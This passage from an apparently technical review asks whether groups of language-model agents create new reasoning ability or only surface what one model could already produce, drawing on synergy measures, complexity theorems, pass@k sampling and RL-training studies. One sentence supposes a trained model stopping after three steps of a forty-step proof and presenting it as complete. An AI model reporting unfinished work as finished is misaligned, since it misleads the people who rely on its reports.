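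The definition of redundancy is a further problem. Riedl used Williams and Beer's measure and checked the results with the smaller-of-the-two rule, but both give positive synergy scores for independent agents that merely keep doing what they were doing. The main safeguard is to compare each score with scores from the same game with its rounds shuffled. But shuffling also disrupts the link between each agent's guess and its own previous one, so the comparison may not rule out this false synergy.

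The third prompt had its clearest effect on alignment. The guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error only under this prompt, and three agents predicted it no better than the best two did. Riedl concludes that the agents had settled into a stable pattern with a lot of overlap between them. They also differed from one another more persistently than agents under the other prompts, with some tending to guess higher and others lower. Since the prompt told them to complement the group, these differences are better evidence that they could follow the instruction than that roles arose unprompted.

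Riedl then tested whether these measures predict success, using only the first ten rounds so that longer games would not appear more synergistic because of their length. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, $p = 0.014$). Since $e^{0.24} \approx 1.27$, each additional unit of redundancy raises the odds ratio for success per unit of synergy by about 27%. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to pursue a common goal and also contribute different things. This is plausible, but Riedl randomly assigned prompts, not levels of synergy, so something else may explain the association. The third prompt's estimated effect on success through increased synergy narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.053$).

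Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents succeeded in 11% of games with the plain prompt, 14% with personas and 5.5% when told to think about others, while groups using the 70B version succeeded in 53% to 61%. For the smaller model, the pooled test of the practical criterion was not significant, and the corrected tests were significant only for the plain prompt on that criterion and only for personas on emergence capacity. The smaller model's agents still differed from one another in 80% to 92% of groups, about as often as agents using the larger models, so different behaviour alone was not enough. Agents using Qwen3, a reasoning model, noticed that the feedback contradicted their own search and kept reconsidering without ever answering, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess in such cases.

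Riedl acknowledges that the results come from a single task and that the pairwise measures miss higher-order synergy. Riedl also does not try to show that a team does better than one agent.

### Whether synergy separates the two readings

One agent that knows both coin tosses can compute their exclusive-or alone. The decomposition still gives one bit of synergy, just as it does when two agents each know one toss and report to a third, because it depends only on the joint probabilities of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$. It does not measure who combines the sources or how much computation that takes. Synergy therefore shows that the answer required both sources, but not that a single agent could not have computed it.

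The guessing game has the same structure. A single agent guessing the total, from 0 to 500, would find any target by binary search in at most nine rounds. The game is hard because the rules divide the total among agents that can't talk to each other. In Riedl's preliminary games, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

Synergy also depends on what one counts as a part. Mediano and colleagues show this by redescribing the two coins so that one part is the exclusive-or of the coins and the other is the first coin. The two descriptions contain the same information, since either can be worked out from the other, but the bit about $Y$ is now unique to one part and the synergy is zero. Mediano and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a theory of parts and wholes ought to give different results for different parts. The dependence is less troubling for separate agents,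 because who holds which information is a fact and not a choice of description. Even so, an operator who gave one agent both coins would remove the need for a group without changing the problem.

Interaction can also make a large difference without any synergy of this kind. In the forty-step proof, a checker raised the writer's chance of success within 100 guesses from almost zero to 98%. If the target is a single fixed proof, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so every term of the decomposition is zero. Using success or failure over many runs as the target avoids this problem, but the decomposition then measures how the agents' behaviour relates to success and doesn't measure how often one agent would succeed alone.

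Riedl and Rosas would probably reply that bringing out a latent solution is synergy. They discuss an earlier study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI model. People improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that even if the AI only drew out what people already knew, this is "the very definition of synergy", because the information is absent from the person's solo answers and appears only when the two interact. They could say the same of a model that writes a correct proof after reading another agent's bug report.

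The reply works if the source is the person's solo answers, but if the source is what the person knows, the same information was already in it and may be unique to it. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine the choice of parts. The information in the solo answers also depends on how many are collected, since a proof missing from a model's first attempt may appear among its first thousand. And if drawing out a latent solution counts as synergy, then both the accessibility reading and the creation reading predict synergy, so finding it can't favor either. Rosas and colleagues were more cautious in 2020, when they called theories that treat emergence as radical novelty "orthogonal" to their own.

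Synergy matters more when nobody can combine the agents' information. If a diagnosis depends on patient records from two hospitals that may not share them, no single agent with all the data is available for comparison, and measuring synergy identifies the questions on which the hospitals have to cooperate. This barrier does not exist for copies of one model working from a shared transcript, because the operator can give any copy everything the others have read.

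## What information theory and computational complexity rule out

Copies of one model that read the same transcript have no separate information to pool, so if they outperform a single copy, the reason must be how they organise the computation. An experiment can show only that a single agent failed, but complexity theory can sometimes show that it had to fail, because the theory proves limits on what any system with given resources can do.

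### One agent can do the group's work

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) represents a group of agents as a diagram with one node per agent per time step. At each step, an agent's text grows by one token, which the agent writes itself or receives from another agent. The *size* of a protocol is the total number of nodes across all agents. Its *depth* is the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which roughly measures elapsed time. Every agent is a copy of the same transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on other positions in the text.

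They prove in Proposition 4.1 that a single agent can carry out any such protocol with the same size, up to a constant factor. In the proof, the single agent writes one transcript that alternates between ordinary tokens and labels naming the agent whose turn it is. After each label, it attends only to the tokens that the named agent would have seen and writes the token that agent would have written. It then looks up whose turn comes next and writes the next label. Each original step takes two tokens, so ten agents that take 1,000 steps each become one agent that writes about 20,000 tokens.

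The strongest possible support for the creation reading would be an exponential gap in computation between a group and every fair comparator. Such a gap is therefore impossible if we measure computation in total steps and the comparator can hold the whole transcript.

Some steps take more computation than others, though. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones in its context. Ten separate texts of 1,000 tokens require about 5 million comparisons between tokens, and one text of 20,000 tokens requires about 200 million. The lone agent may therefore need forty times as much computation for attention, which matters for running costs but is far from an exponential gap.

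The proof also constructs a new transformer for the lone agent, so it doesn't show that an existing model could keep ten roles apart in one transcript. An operator can avoid this problem by calling the same model for each role in turn, with a separate context for each. This is slower than running a group, but if the agents are copies of one model, each possible outcome is as likely as it is with the group, so no experiment on the quality of the answers could distinguish the two.

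### Elapsed time and room for input

A group of $w$ agents can save time, but the depth is at least the size divided by $w$, so the group finishes at most $w$ times as fast as it would by taking the same steps one by one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues divide an input of length $N$ equally among the agents and find that the actual saving depends on the task.

In recall, the input is a list of pairs, such as names and phone numbers, and the task is to find the number for one name. Each agent searches its own part of the list, and the one that finds the name reports the number. This takes a constant number of steps however long the list is, but attention lets a single transformer do the same, so the group saves no time. The only benefit is that no agent has to hold the complete list.

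State tracking means following something through a long series of changes. The simplest case is finding the parity of a string of bits. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' model, a single agent needs a number of steps proportional to the string's length, say 1,024 steps for 1,024 bits. If 32 agents take 32 bits each, they finish their parts in 32 steps and can combine the results in pairs over five more rounds. This cuts the elapsed time to about 37 steps without reducing the total work.

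Multi-hop reasoning chains several lookups together, as in "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" Nobody can look up the boss before someone has found the friend. If different agents hold the relevant facts, they have to pass on each intermediate answer, and adding agents does not shorten the chain.

| Task | Depth | Messages | Size | What the group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Constant | Constant | Proportional to $w$ | Room for a longer input |
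| State tracking | At most about $N/w + \log w$ | Proportional to $w$ | Proportional to $N$ | Room and time |
| Reasoning over $k$ hops | At most about $k$ | Proportional to $k$ | At most about $wk$ | Room, at the cost of many messages |

Multiple agents cannot save time without exchanging more messages. If a fixed number of messages is enough however many agents share the input, a single agent can solve the task in a fixed number of steps, so sharing the input saves no time.

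Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that communication can require exponentially fewer agents than voting. If every agent sees the whole bit string, writes only about $\log N$ tokens, and votes on the parity, the number of voters needed grows at least as fast as $2^{N^c}$ for some constant $c > 0$, whereas $N$ agents that communicate get the right answer in about $\log N$ steps. The gap over this sampled baseline exists only because each voter has so little time, since one voter with $N$ steps would solve the problem alone.

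The gap also depends on a simplified model of attention in which each unit reads a single position. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that transformers can compute parity and much else in a single pass if their width and numerical precision can grow with the input.

### When the context is too short

The simulation requires the lone agent's context to hold the entire input and everything the agents write. If ten agents each fill a window of 100,000 tokens, the lone agent needs a window of at least a million.

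Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove what a model can solve when its context window holds only about $S$ tokens. If the model keeps a single running text and summarises or deletes old parts to make room, it can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve with memory proportional to $S$, however well it chooses what to keep. If it uses recursion, it pauses, passes a subproblem to a fresh instance of itself with its own context, and gets back only the answer. That instance can call further instances. With unlimited nesting, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time exponential in $S$ ($2^{O(S)}$). Complexity theorists widely believe that the second class of problems is larger, but they have not proved it.

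An experiment with Go on a four-by-four board suggests that separate contexts also help in practice. Yang and colleagues trained the same small network on the same game searches in three formats, then tested it on longer searches than it had seen in training. It reproduced the whole search correctly in 38.5% of cases with recursive calls, 5.6% with a running text that it could condense, and 1.0% with plain step-by-step output.

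This is the theoretical result that most favors the creation reading, if the instances count as a group. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes each call as a new instance with the same weights and an isolated context, a description that also fits many multi-agent systems. But Yang and colleagues also prove that, at the same window size, more elaborate controllers with several models and tools solve no additional problems unless those models or tools are more powerful. The gain comes from separate contexts, and a single model can achieve all of it by calling itself.

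The result has other limits. Each call still has to fit the input it needs into its window. Calls may have to be nested exponentially deep, and something outside the window has to store all the paused contexts. The theorem also treats a tool as a fixed function from queries to replies, which excludes a file that the agent can rewrite. With a large enough file as working memory, a lone agent could exceed the limit on running texts without calling any copies.

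### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give an information-theoretic argument, published in April, that a single agent should do at least as well as a group. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to the single agent, including its reasoning so far, and $M$ the messages that the agents in a group pass along. The argument has four steps:

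1. The single agent reads all of $C$, while the group's final answer depends on $M$.
2. The messages are a function of the context, $M = g(C)$, possibly with some randomness that is unrelated to $Y$.
3. By the data processing inequality, processing cannot add information about the answer, so $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$.
4. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any reader of $X$ can achieve. Then $P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$.

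The fourth step holds because a reader of $C$ can apply $g$, produce the same messages, and answer as the group would. This reader errs as often as the group does, so the best reader of $C$ errs at most that often.

The argument is valid but proves less than it seems to, because in many systems the agent that gives the final answer sees the original question and documents as well as the messages. If it sees all of $C$, the relevant quantity is $I(Y;C,M)$, which equals $I(Y;C)$ when the messages depend only on the context. The theory then predicts that an ideal single agent and an ideal final agent in a multi-agent system would perform equally well.

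The proof also does not include token budgets. The reader in the fourth step produces the group's messages without using any tokens, but an actual agent would have to use tokens to produce them.

Messages between agents can lose information. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts the limit at about 15 to 17 bits per sampled token, because a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. The internal state from which the model samples the token is a thousand to ten thousand times larger. But a copy of the model that reads the complete transcript can recompute the internal states, since it has the same weights. The loss is more serious when agents pass on only summaries.

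### Private data, tools, weights and long contexts

If an agent has data that the lone agent lacks, $M$ is no longer a function of $C$. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Alone, each can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. Sharing these estimates doesn't help, but sharing the connector types shows whether they match, as with the two coins in the exclusive-or example.

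When data is divided between agents, a conversation can also provably require fewer bits than a single message. Suppose one agent has a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. If the second agent names the entry, which takes 10 bits, the first can answer with one more. If the first agent has to send a message without knowing the query, it needs bits in proportion to the size of the table. Chu and Shen tested this on tables of 16 and 64 entries with Qwen3.5-27B and a limit of 64 tokens on messages. The answer was right in all 100 cases when the second agent asked first, and in 74 when the first agent sent entries one by one without knowing the query. The advantage disappeared when a program packed the whole table into a compact code that fitted within the limit.

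Tools such as search engines and laboratory instruments can return information that isn't in $C$, but a calculator can't, because its output follows from its input. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes a similar distinction for discussions. If agents only process one another's outputs, their information about the evidence cannot increase from round to round, but it can if someone consults the evidence again. A lone agent with the same tools could also consult the evidence again.

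When the agents have different weights, the argument doesn't show that the lone agent would do as well as the group. Suppose the question is about the capital of a country, and only agent B learned it in training. If we treat the capital as fixed, the question alone determines the answer, and the inequality holds only because the ideal reader knows facts that the lone agent never learned. If we treat the capital as unknown, B's weights contain information about it that isn't in $C$, so the second step of the argument fails.

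Tran and Kiela make an exception for agents that use long contexts badly. Let $\tilde{C}$ be the part of the context that the lone agent effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that $C$ has at least as much information as $M$, but $\tilde{C}$ may have less.

For example, suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and a long file records it in only one place. A single agent that misses it 30% of the time, and then guesses, is right 85% of the time. Two agents that each read half the file, and together miss it only 10% of the time, are right 95% of the time. Tran and Kiela tested for such a reversal in experiments with equal budgets, but the theorem doesn't predict how bad the single agent's reading has to be before the group wins. One model could also read the two halves in separate calls.

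Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a November paper named after a method for comparing groups and single agents fairly, states the argument more carefully. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be the evidence that every agent receives, $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ the evidence that only one agent each receives, and $H$ the complete transcript of their discussion. Proposition 3.1 is that

$$I(Y; X_1,\ldots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0$$

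for every way of organising the discussion. If the private evidence adds nothing to the shared evidence, neither does the transcript. An ideal reader of the shared evidence then does as well as one who also reads the discussion. The proof applies the data processing inequality once, because the transcript depends only on the agents' evidence and on randomness unrelated to $Y$.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says that this applies to ideal readers who get no outside feedback, and that it doesn't imply that voting beats debate, or the reverse, with equal resources. According to the paper, communication can still raise accuracy if the agents have different evidence, if an external verifier checks their answers, or if they run different models that tend to make different mistakes. Using different models can help even when the agents share all their evidence, because actual models make mistakes that an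 ideal reader would avoid.

### Information that a limited reader can use

The strongest objection to these theorems is that language models are far from ideal readers, and the gap is extreme in mathematics. The statement of a theorem already determines whether it is true, so an ideal reader is never wrong about any theorem and needs no proof. Shannon's information theory does not account for the work of getting from the statement to the answer, which is the whole difficulty for mathematicians.

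Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, include this cost by restricting the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods the reader is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after reading $X$ is the average surprise under the best of these methods:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

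where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that method $f$ gives to the outcome $y$ after seeing $x$. Usable information is the amount by which reading $X$ reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

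Suppose a message says either "attack" or "retreat", with equal probability, and the sender adds random padding and encrypts it with RSA. Anyone may know the public key, but decrypting requires a private key. Someone with unlimited time could work out the private key from the public one, so the encrypted text and the public key together have one bit of mutual information with the message. For a reader who has a day and no private key, the usable information is practically zero. Once someone decrypts the text, it is one bit. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although the data processing inequality rules out such an increase in Shannon information.

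Suppose one agent has the private key and every agent has the public key and the encrypted text. The public key determines the private key, so the private key adds no Shannon information, and the condition of Proposition 3.1 holds. But if the agent with the private key tells the others the decrypted message, their accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The proposition is still true, but it doesn't apply to agents with limited computing power.

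Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea to what a limited reader can learn from data. They look for the program $P$ that runs within a time limit $T$ and gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)] \,\big\}.$$

The program's length, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the reader can extract. The second term, evaluated for $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, the information that still looks random.

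A cipher can also turn a short key into a long stream of bits that look random by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a 128-bit key produces a million bits this way, their Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. But if the cipher is secure, a reader with limited computing time and no key can't distinguish the stream from a million coin tosses. For that reader, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. With the key, the reader can regenerate the whole stream.

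Computation can also produce structure that an observer can learn. Someone with unlimited time could predict Conway's Game of Life by running its short rules. An observer with limited time does better by learning how the patterns that form on the grid move and collide, which takes a longer program than the rules.

A message between agents can therefore contain usable information that was not usable in the shared context, as when one agent proves a lemma and another builds on it. Chu and Shen observed a small effect of this kind. When Qwen3.5-27B received the full 1,024-entry table in compact code, it answered 22 of 25 queries correctly with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. It answered all 25 with up to 32,768 tokens, or with up to 4,096 if another agent sent only the relevant entry.

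This is a good answer to Tran and Kiela's theorem, but it doesn't show that a second agent is necessary. An agent with the private key can decrypt the message and write the plaintext in its own notes. If nobody has the key and breaking the cipher takes $2^{100}$ steps, a million agents sharing the work still need about $2^{80}$ steps each. The exception is when the key's owner won't hand it over, because the other agents then need the owner's help.

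### Writing out steps

A model also makes information usable for itself when it writes out its reasoning before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much this adds. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Circuits of reasonable size can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including majority-vote gates.

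Tracking five cups as someone swaps them in pairs illustrates the limit. Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuit can track an arbitrarily long series of swaps. But if the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every step is easy. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that $T$ written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with about $T$ gates can compute.

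Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, transformers solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers generally assume, without a proof, that a single pass cannot solve all of these problems. The problems a single pass can solve lie in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it remains open whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals $\mathsf{P}$.

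In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) avoid such assumptions by comparing longer chains with shorter ones. They prove that some problems are solvable in about $n^2$ steps on inputs of length $n$, but not by any transformer limited to about $n^{1.9}$ steps. The same holds for any reasonable number of steps $r(n) \geq n$ and any slightly higher power of it. If Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' simulation carries over to this somewhat different model of a transformer, as seems likely, then a problem that is too hard for one agent with about $r(n)$ steps is also too hard for any group of copies with about $r(n)$ steps in total.

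None of these gains requires a second agent. A token affects later steps in the same way whether the model wrote it or received it from another agent. If agents that answer without any written reasoning take turns for ten rounds, each reading the previous answer, they form a chain of ten steps. The extra steps may fully explain any improvement over a single pass. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that a transformer gains similar power from running its layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so the steps need not be text.

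These theorems describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights. A trained model may be able to write a forty-step proof but still stop after the third step and present the proof as complete. A reviewer's objection can then get it to continue. No theorem about transformers in general predicts how often that happens, or whether an automatic prompt to check again would have worked as well.

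## Testing whether one model could already produce the answer

Researchers have to test what a particular trained model would have done without the other agents, because no theorem predicts it. Suppose several copies of one model, with fixed weights, prove a theorem that a single copy failed to prove. Three experiments on the single model give direct evidence about whether it could already produce the proof.

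| Experiment on the single model | If the solution was already available | If the interaction created it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample it many times and apply the group's checker | Correct answers turn up, and more attempts find more of them | No correct answer turns up, however many attempts it makes |
| Calculate the probability it gives to the group's solution | The solution is about as likely as the model's own writing | At least one step is extremely unlikely |
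| Let it play every role in one context | It does as well as the group | It does worse than the group |

The role-playing experiment can't show by itself whether the group has a new capability or only gains access to solutions that already existed. If the lone model matches the group, several agents were unnecessary, but the exchange between a proposer and a critic may still achieve something that plain sampling can't. If the lone model does worse, that may only be because it could see its earlier reasoning while criticising it.

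### Sampling and what failure proves

Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.001$, that chance is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. It is only 1% for ten attempts, so the same model would look incapable in a short test.

Nobody knows $p$ in advance. One could put the observed success rate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives results that are too low on average. The paper's method is to draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

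$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. If one of ten samples is correct, half of the selections of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 41%. The estimator is unbiased because it averages over every selection of $k$ samples, and each selection is equivalent to $k$ independent attempts.

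Sampling can refute the creation reading for a particular problem but can't confirm it. One genuine success shows that the model could already produce the answer, so the capability existed before in some form. If all $n$ attempts fail, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate $p$ is below about $3/n$, because a higher $p$ would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. A thousand failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million attempts, and the forty-step proof discussed earlier would need over three trillion.

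A single model's success also doesn't rule out the weaker claim about budgets, because the group can still find the proof within a budget too small for one model to find it alone.

### Lucky guesses

Researchers usually count an attempt as correct if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. This inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which researchers often use to test models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024.

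*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@$\tau$, the share of problems on which at least a proportion $\tau$ of the attempts are correct. Random guessing scores close to zero unless $\tau$ is tiny. But the measure also discards genuine solutions that the model rarely finds, which are the ones in dispute.

Checking the reasoning avoids this loss. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked it by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. The model had solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. One case was unclear, and the model had reasoned correctly at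 least once on five of the other six.

Checking reasoning by hand can also miss errors. One of the two solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, only because two errors cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. Computer-checked proofs and thorough tests of programs are safer, because a model is very unlikely to pass them by luck.

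### The probability of the group's solution

An experimenter can show a model the group's finished solution and calculate how likely the model was to write that text. Because this probability is tiny for any long text, researchers use perplexity, which averages over the tokens. If $q_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $t$ of a solution with $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{PPL} = (q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T)^{-1/T}.$$

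A perplexity of 1.2 means the model gave each token a probability of about 83% on average. If the group's solution has no higher perplexity than the model's own solutions, it resembles what the model writes alone.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a decisive step that the model is very unlikely to write. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.20, and we replace one ordinary token with one that has a probability of one in a million because it begins an unusual construction. The perplexity rises only to about 1.22, although the model is now over 800,000 times less likely to write the proof.

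*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes a way to locate such a step. The experimenter gives the model the first $t$ steps of a verified solution and records how often it completes the rest. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each step of a forty-step proof right, the completion rate doubles with each step supplied. If the model lacks one idea, the rate stays near zero until the experimenter supplies that idea, and then jumps. For a group's solution, one could check whether the jump comes at a step that another agent's message suggested.

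The same approach can measure probabilities too small to measure by sampling complete attempts. In the forty-step example, an experimenter could make 100 attempts at each step, starting from the correct earlier steps, and multiply the forty success rates. This takes 4,000 short attempts instead of trillions of complete ones, and usually gives the probability to within a factor of about two. The result covers only one route to the proof, so the model's chance of finding a proof by any route may be higher.

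### Does reinforcement learning add ability or sharpen it?

Researchers developed many of these tests in a parallel dispute about single models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker grades a model's attempts, and training makes the kind it accepts more likely. Given one attempt, the trained model usually scores much higher than the base model, which is the same model before this training. The dispute is over whether training added reasoning ability or made the model more reliable at what the base model could already do.

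Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models from several families on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several stages of training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

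| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

An average over problems can behave like this because training affects problems differently. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. It scores 10% with one attempt per problem and over 99% with fifty. If training makes it always solve four of the problems and never the other six, it scores 40% with one attempt or fifty. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that the losses occur because, on hard problems, training can commit the model to a common wrong approach before it finds a rare correct one.

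When Yue and colleagues sampled models repeatedly on AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, as it did to its own more typical answers. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. The repeated sampling is much stronger evidence for this than the perplexity test, which covered only two problems.

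They found one exception, distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model. Distillation raised the results no matter how many attempts the model was given, and the added ability came from the stronger model.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that lucky guesses let the base models catch up. They had another language model grade the reasoning several times, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

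Wen and colleagues also prove that this kind of training favors valid reasoning. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Let $p_c$ be the probability of valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that valid reasoning gives the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for flawed reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average score of a valid attempt is

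$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

which is positive if $\alpha > \beta$. This explains why valid reasoning becomes more common, but the model has to produce some valid reasoning before GRPO can reward it. The theorem therefore fits the view that training sharpens existing ability.

In 2025, the developers of prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) argued that training could expand a model's reasoning if it ran for long enough. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with thousands of attempts on many questions. The second version and its base model both solved 2,388 questions. Only the second version solved another 48, and only the base model solved another 175.

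Chance accounts for some of this turnover. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first will solve it and a 23% chance that only the second will. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance suggests that training made the model lose some solutions. Training also produced convincing gains on a few kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring graphs, where the first version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

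### Newer results from 2026

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group fails, because all the rewards then equal the average. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, all eight attempts in a group fail 99% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this limit. They found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times for each of five models.

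Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. Of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed on a test problem, the trained models solved 226. They also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, as in distillation, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from them and how much came from the choice of problems.

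Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 15.2% of one standard set of mathematics problems in one attempt, although Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to grade solutions to harder problems. With 256 attempts, it solved 10% of AIME 2025, less than half of what the same number of random guesses would achieve. The test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, may have held it back. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to work within those conditions.

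Qu used simpler tasks and controlled what the models had already learned. The tasks involve two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, starting again at zero after nine. Qu trained three small models until each could do both operations almost perfectly, but never showed them a problem that combined the two. When tested on 150 new problems that required such combinations, with 64 attempts at each, none of the models solved any.

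Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three models. Two stayed at zero, but Gemma-3-1B's average success rate on a single attempt rose to 48%. Training records later showed that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. At that success rate, about one in 21,000, the 9,600 attempts in the original test would usually all fail. By the $3/n$ rule, 9,600 failures rule out only rates above about one in 3,200.

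Reinforcement learning worked on the models that had stayed at zero once they had been trained on a small number of examples. After training on 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 6% of single attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%.

These results may explain why other experiments disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. A model can learn a combination from the reward only if it occasionally produces one. Qu describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned through reinforcement learning to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement on combined problems unless the model had first seen worked examples of combinations. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*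 (2026) started from a model with no ability in the test domain and concluded that reinforcement learning "maintains compositional ability but does not create it". In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills rarely carried over to problems that needed both, and accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

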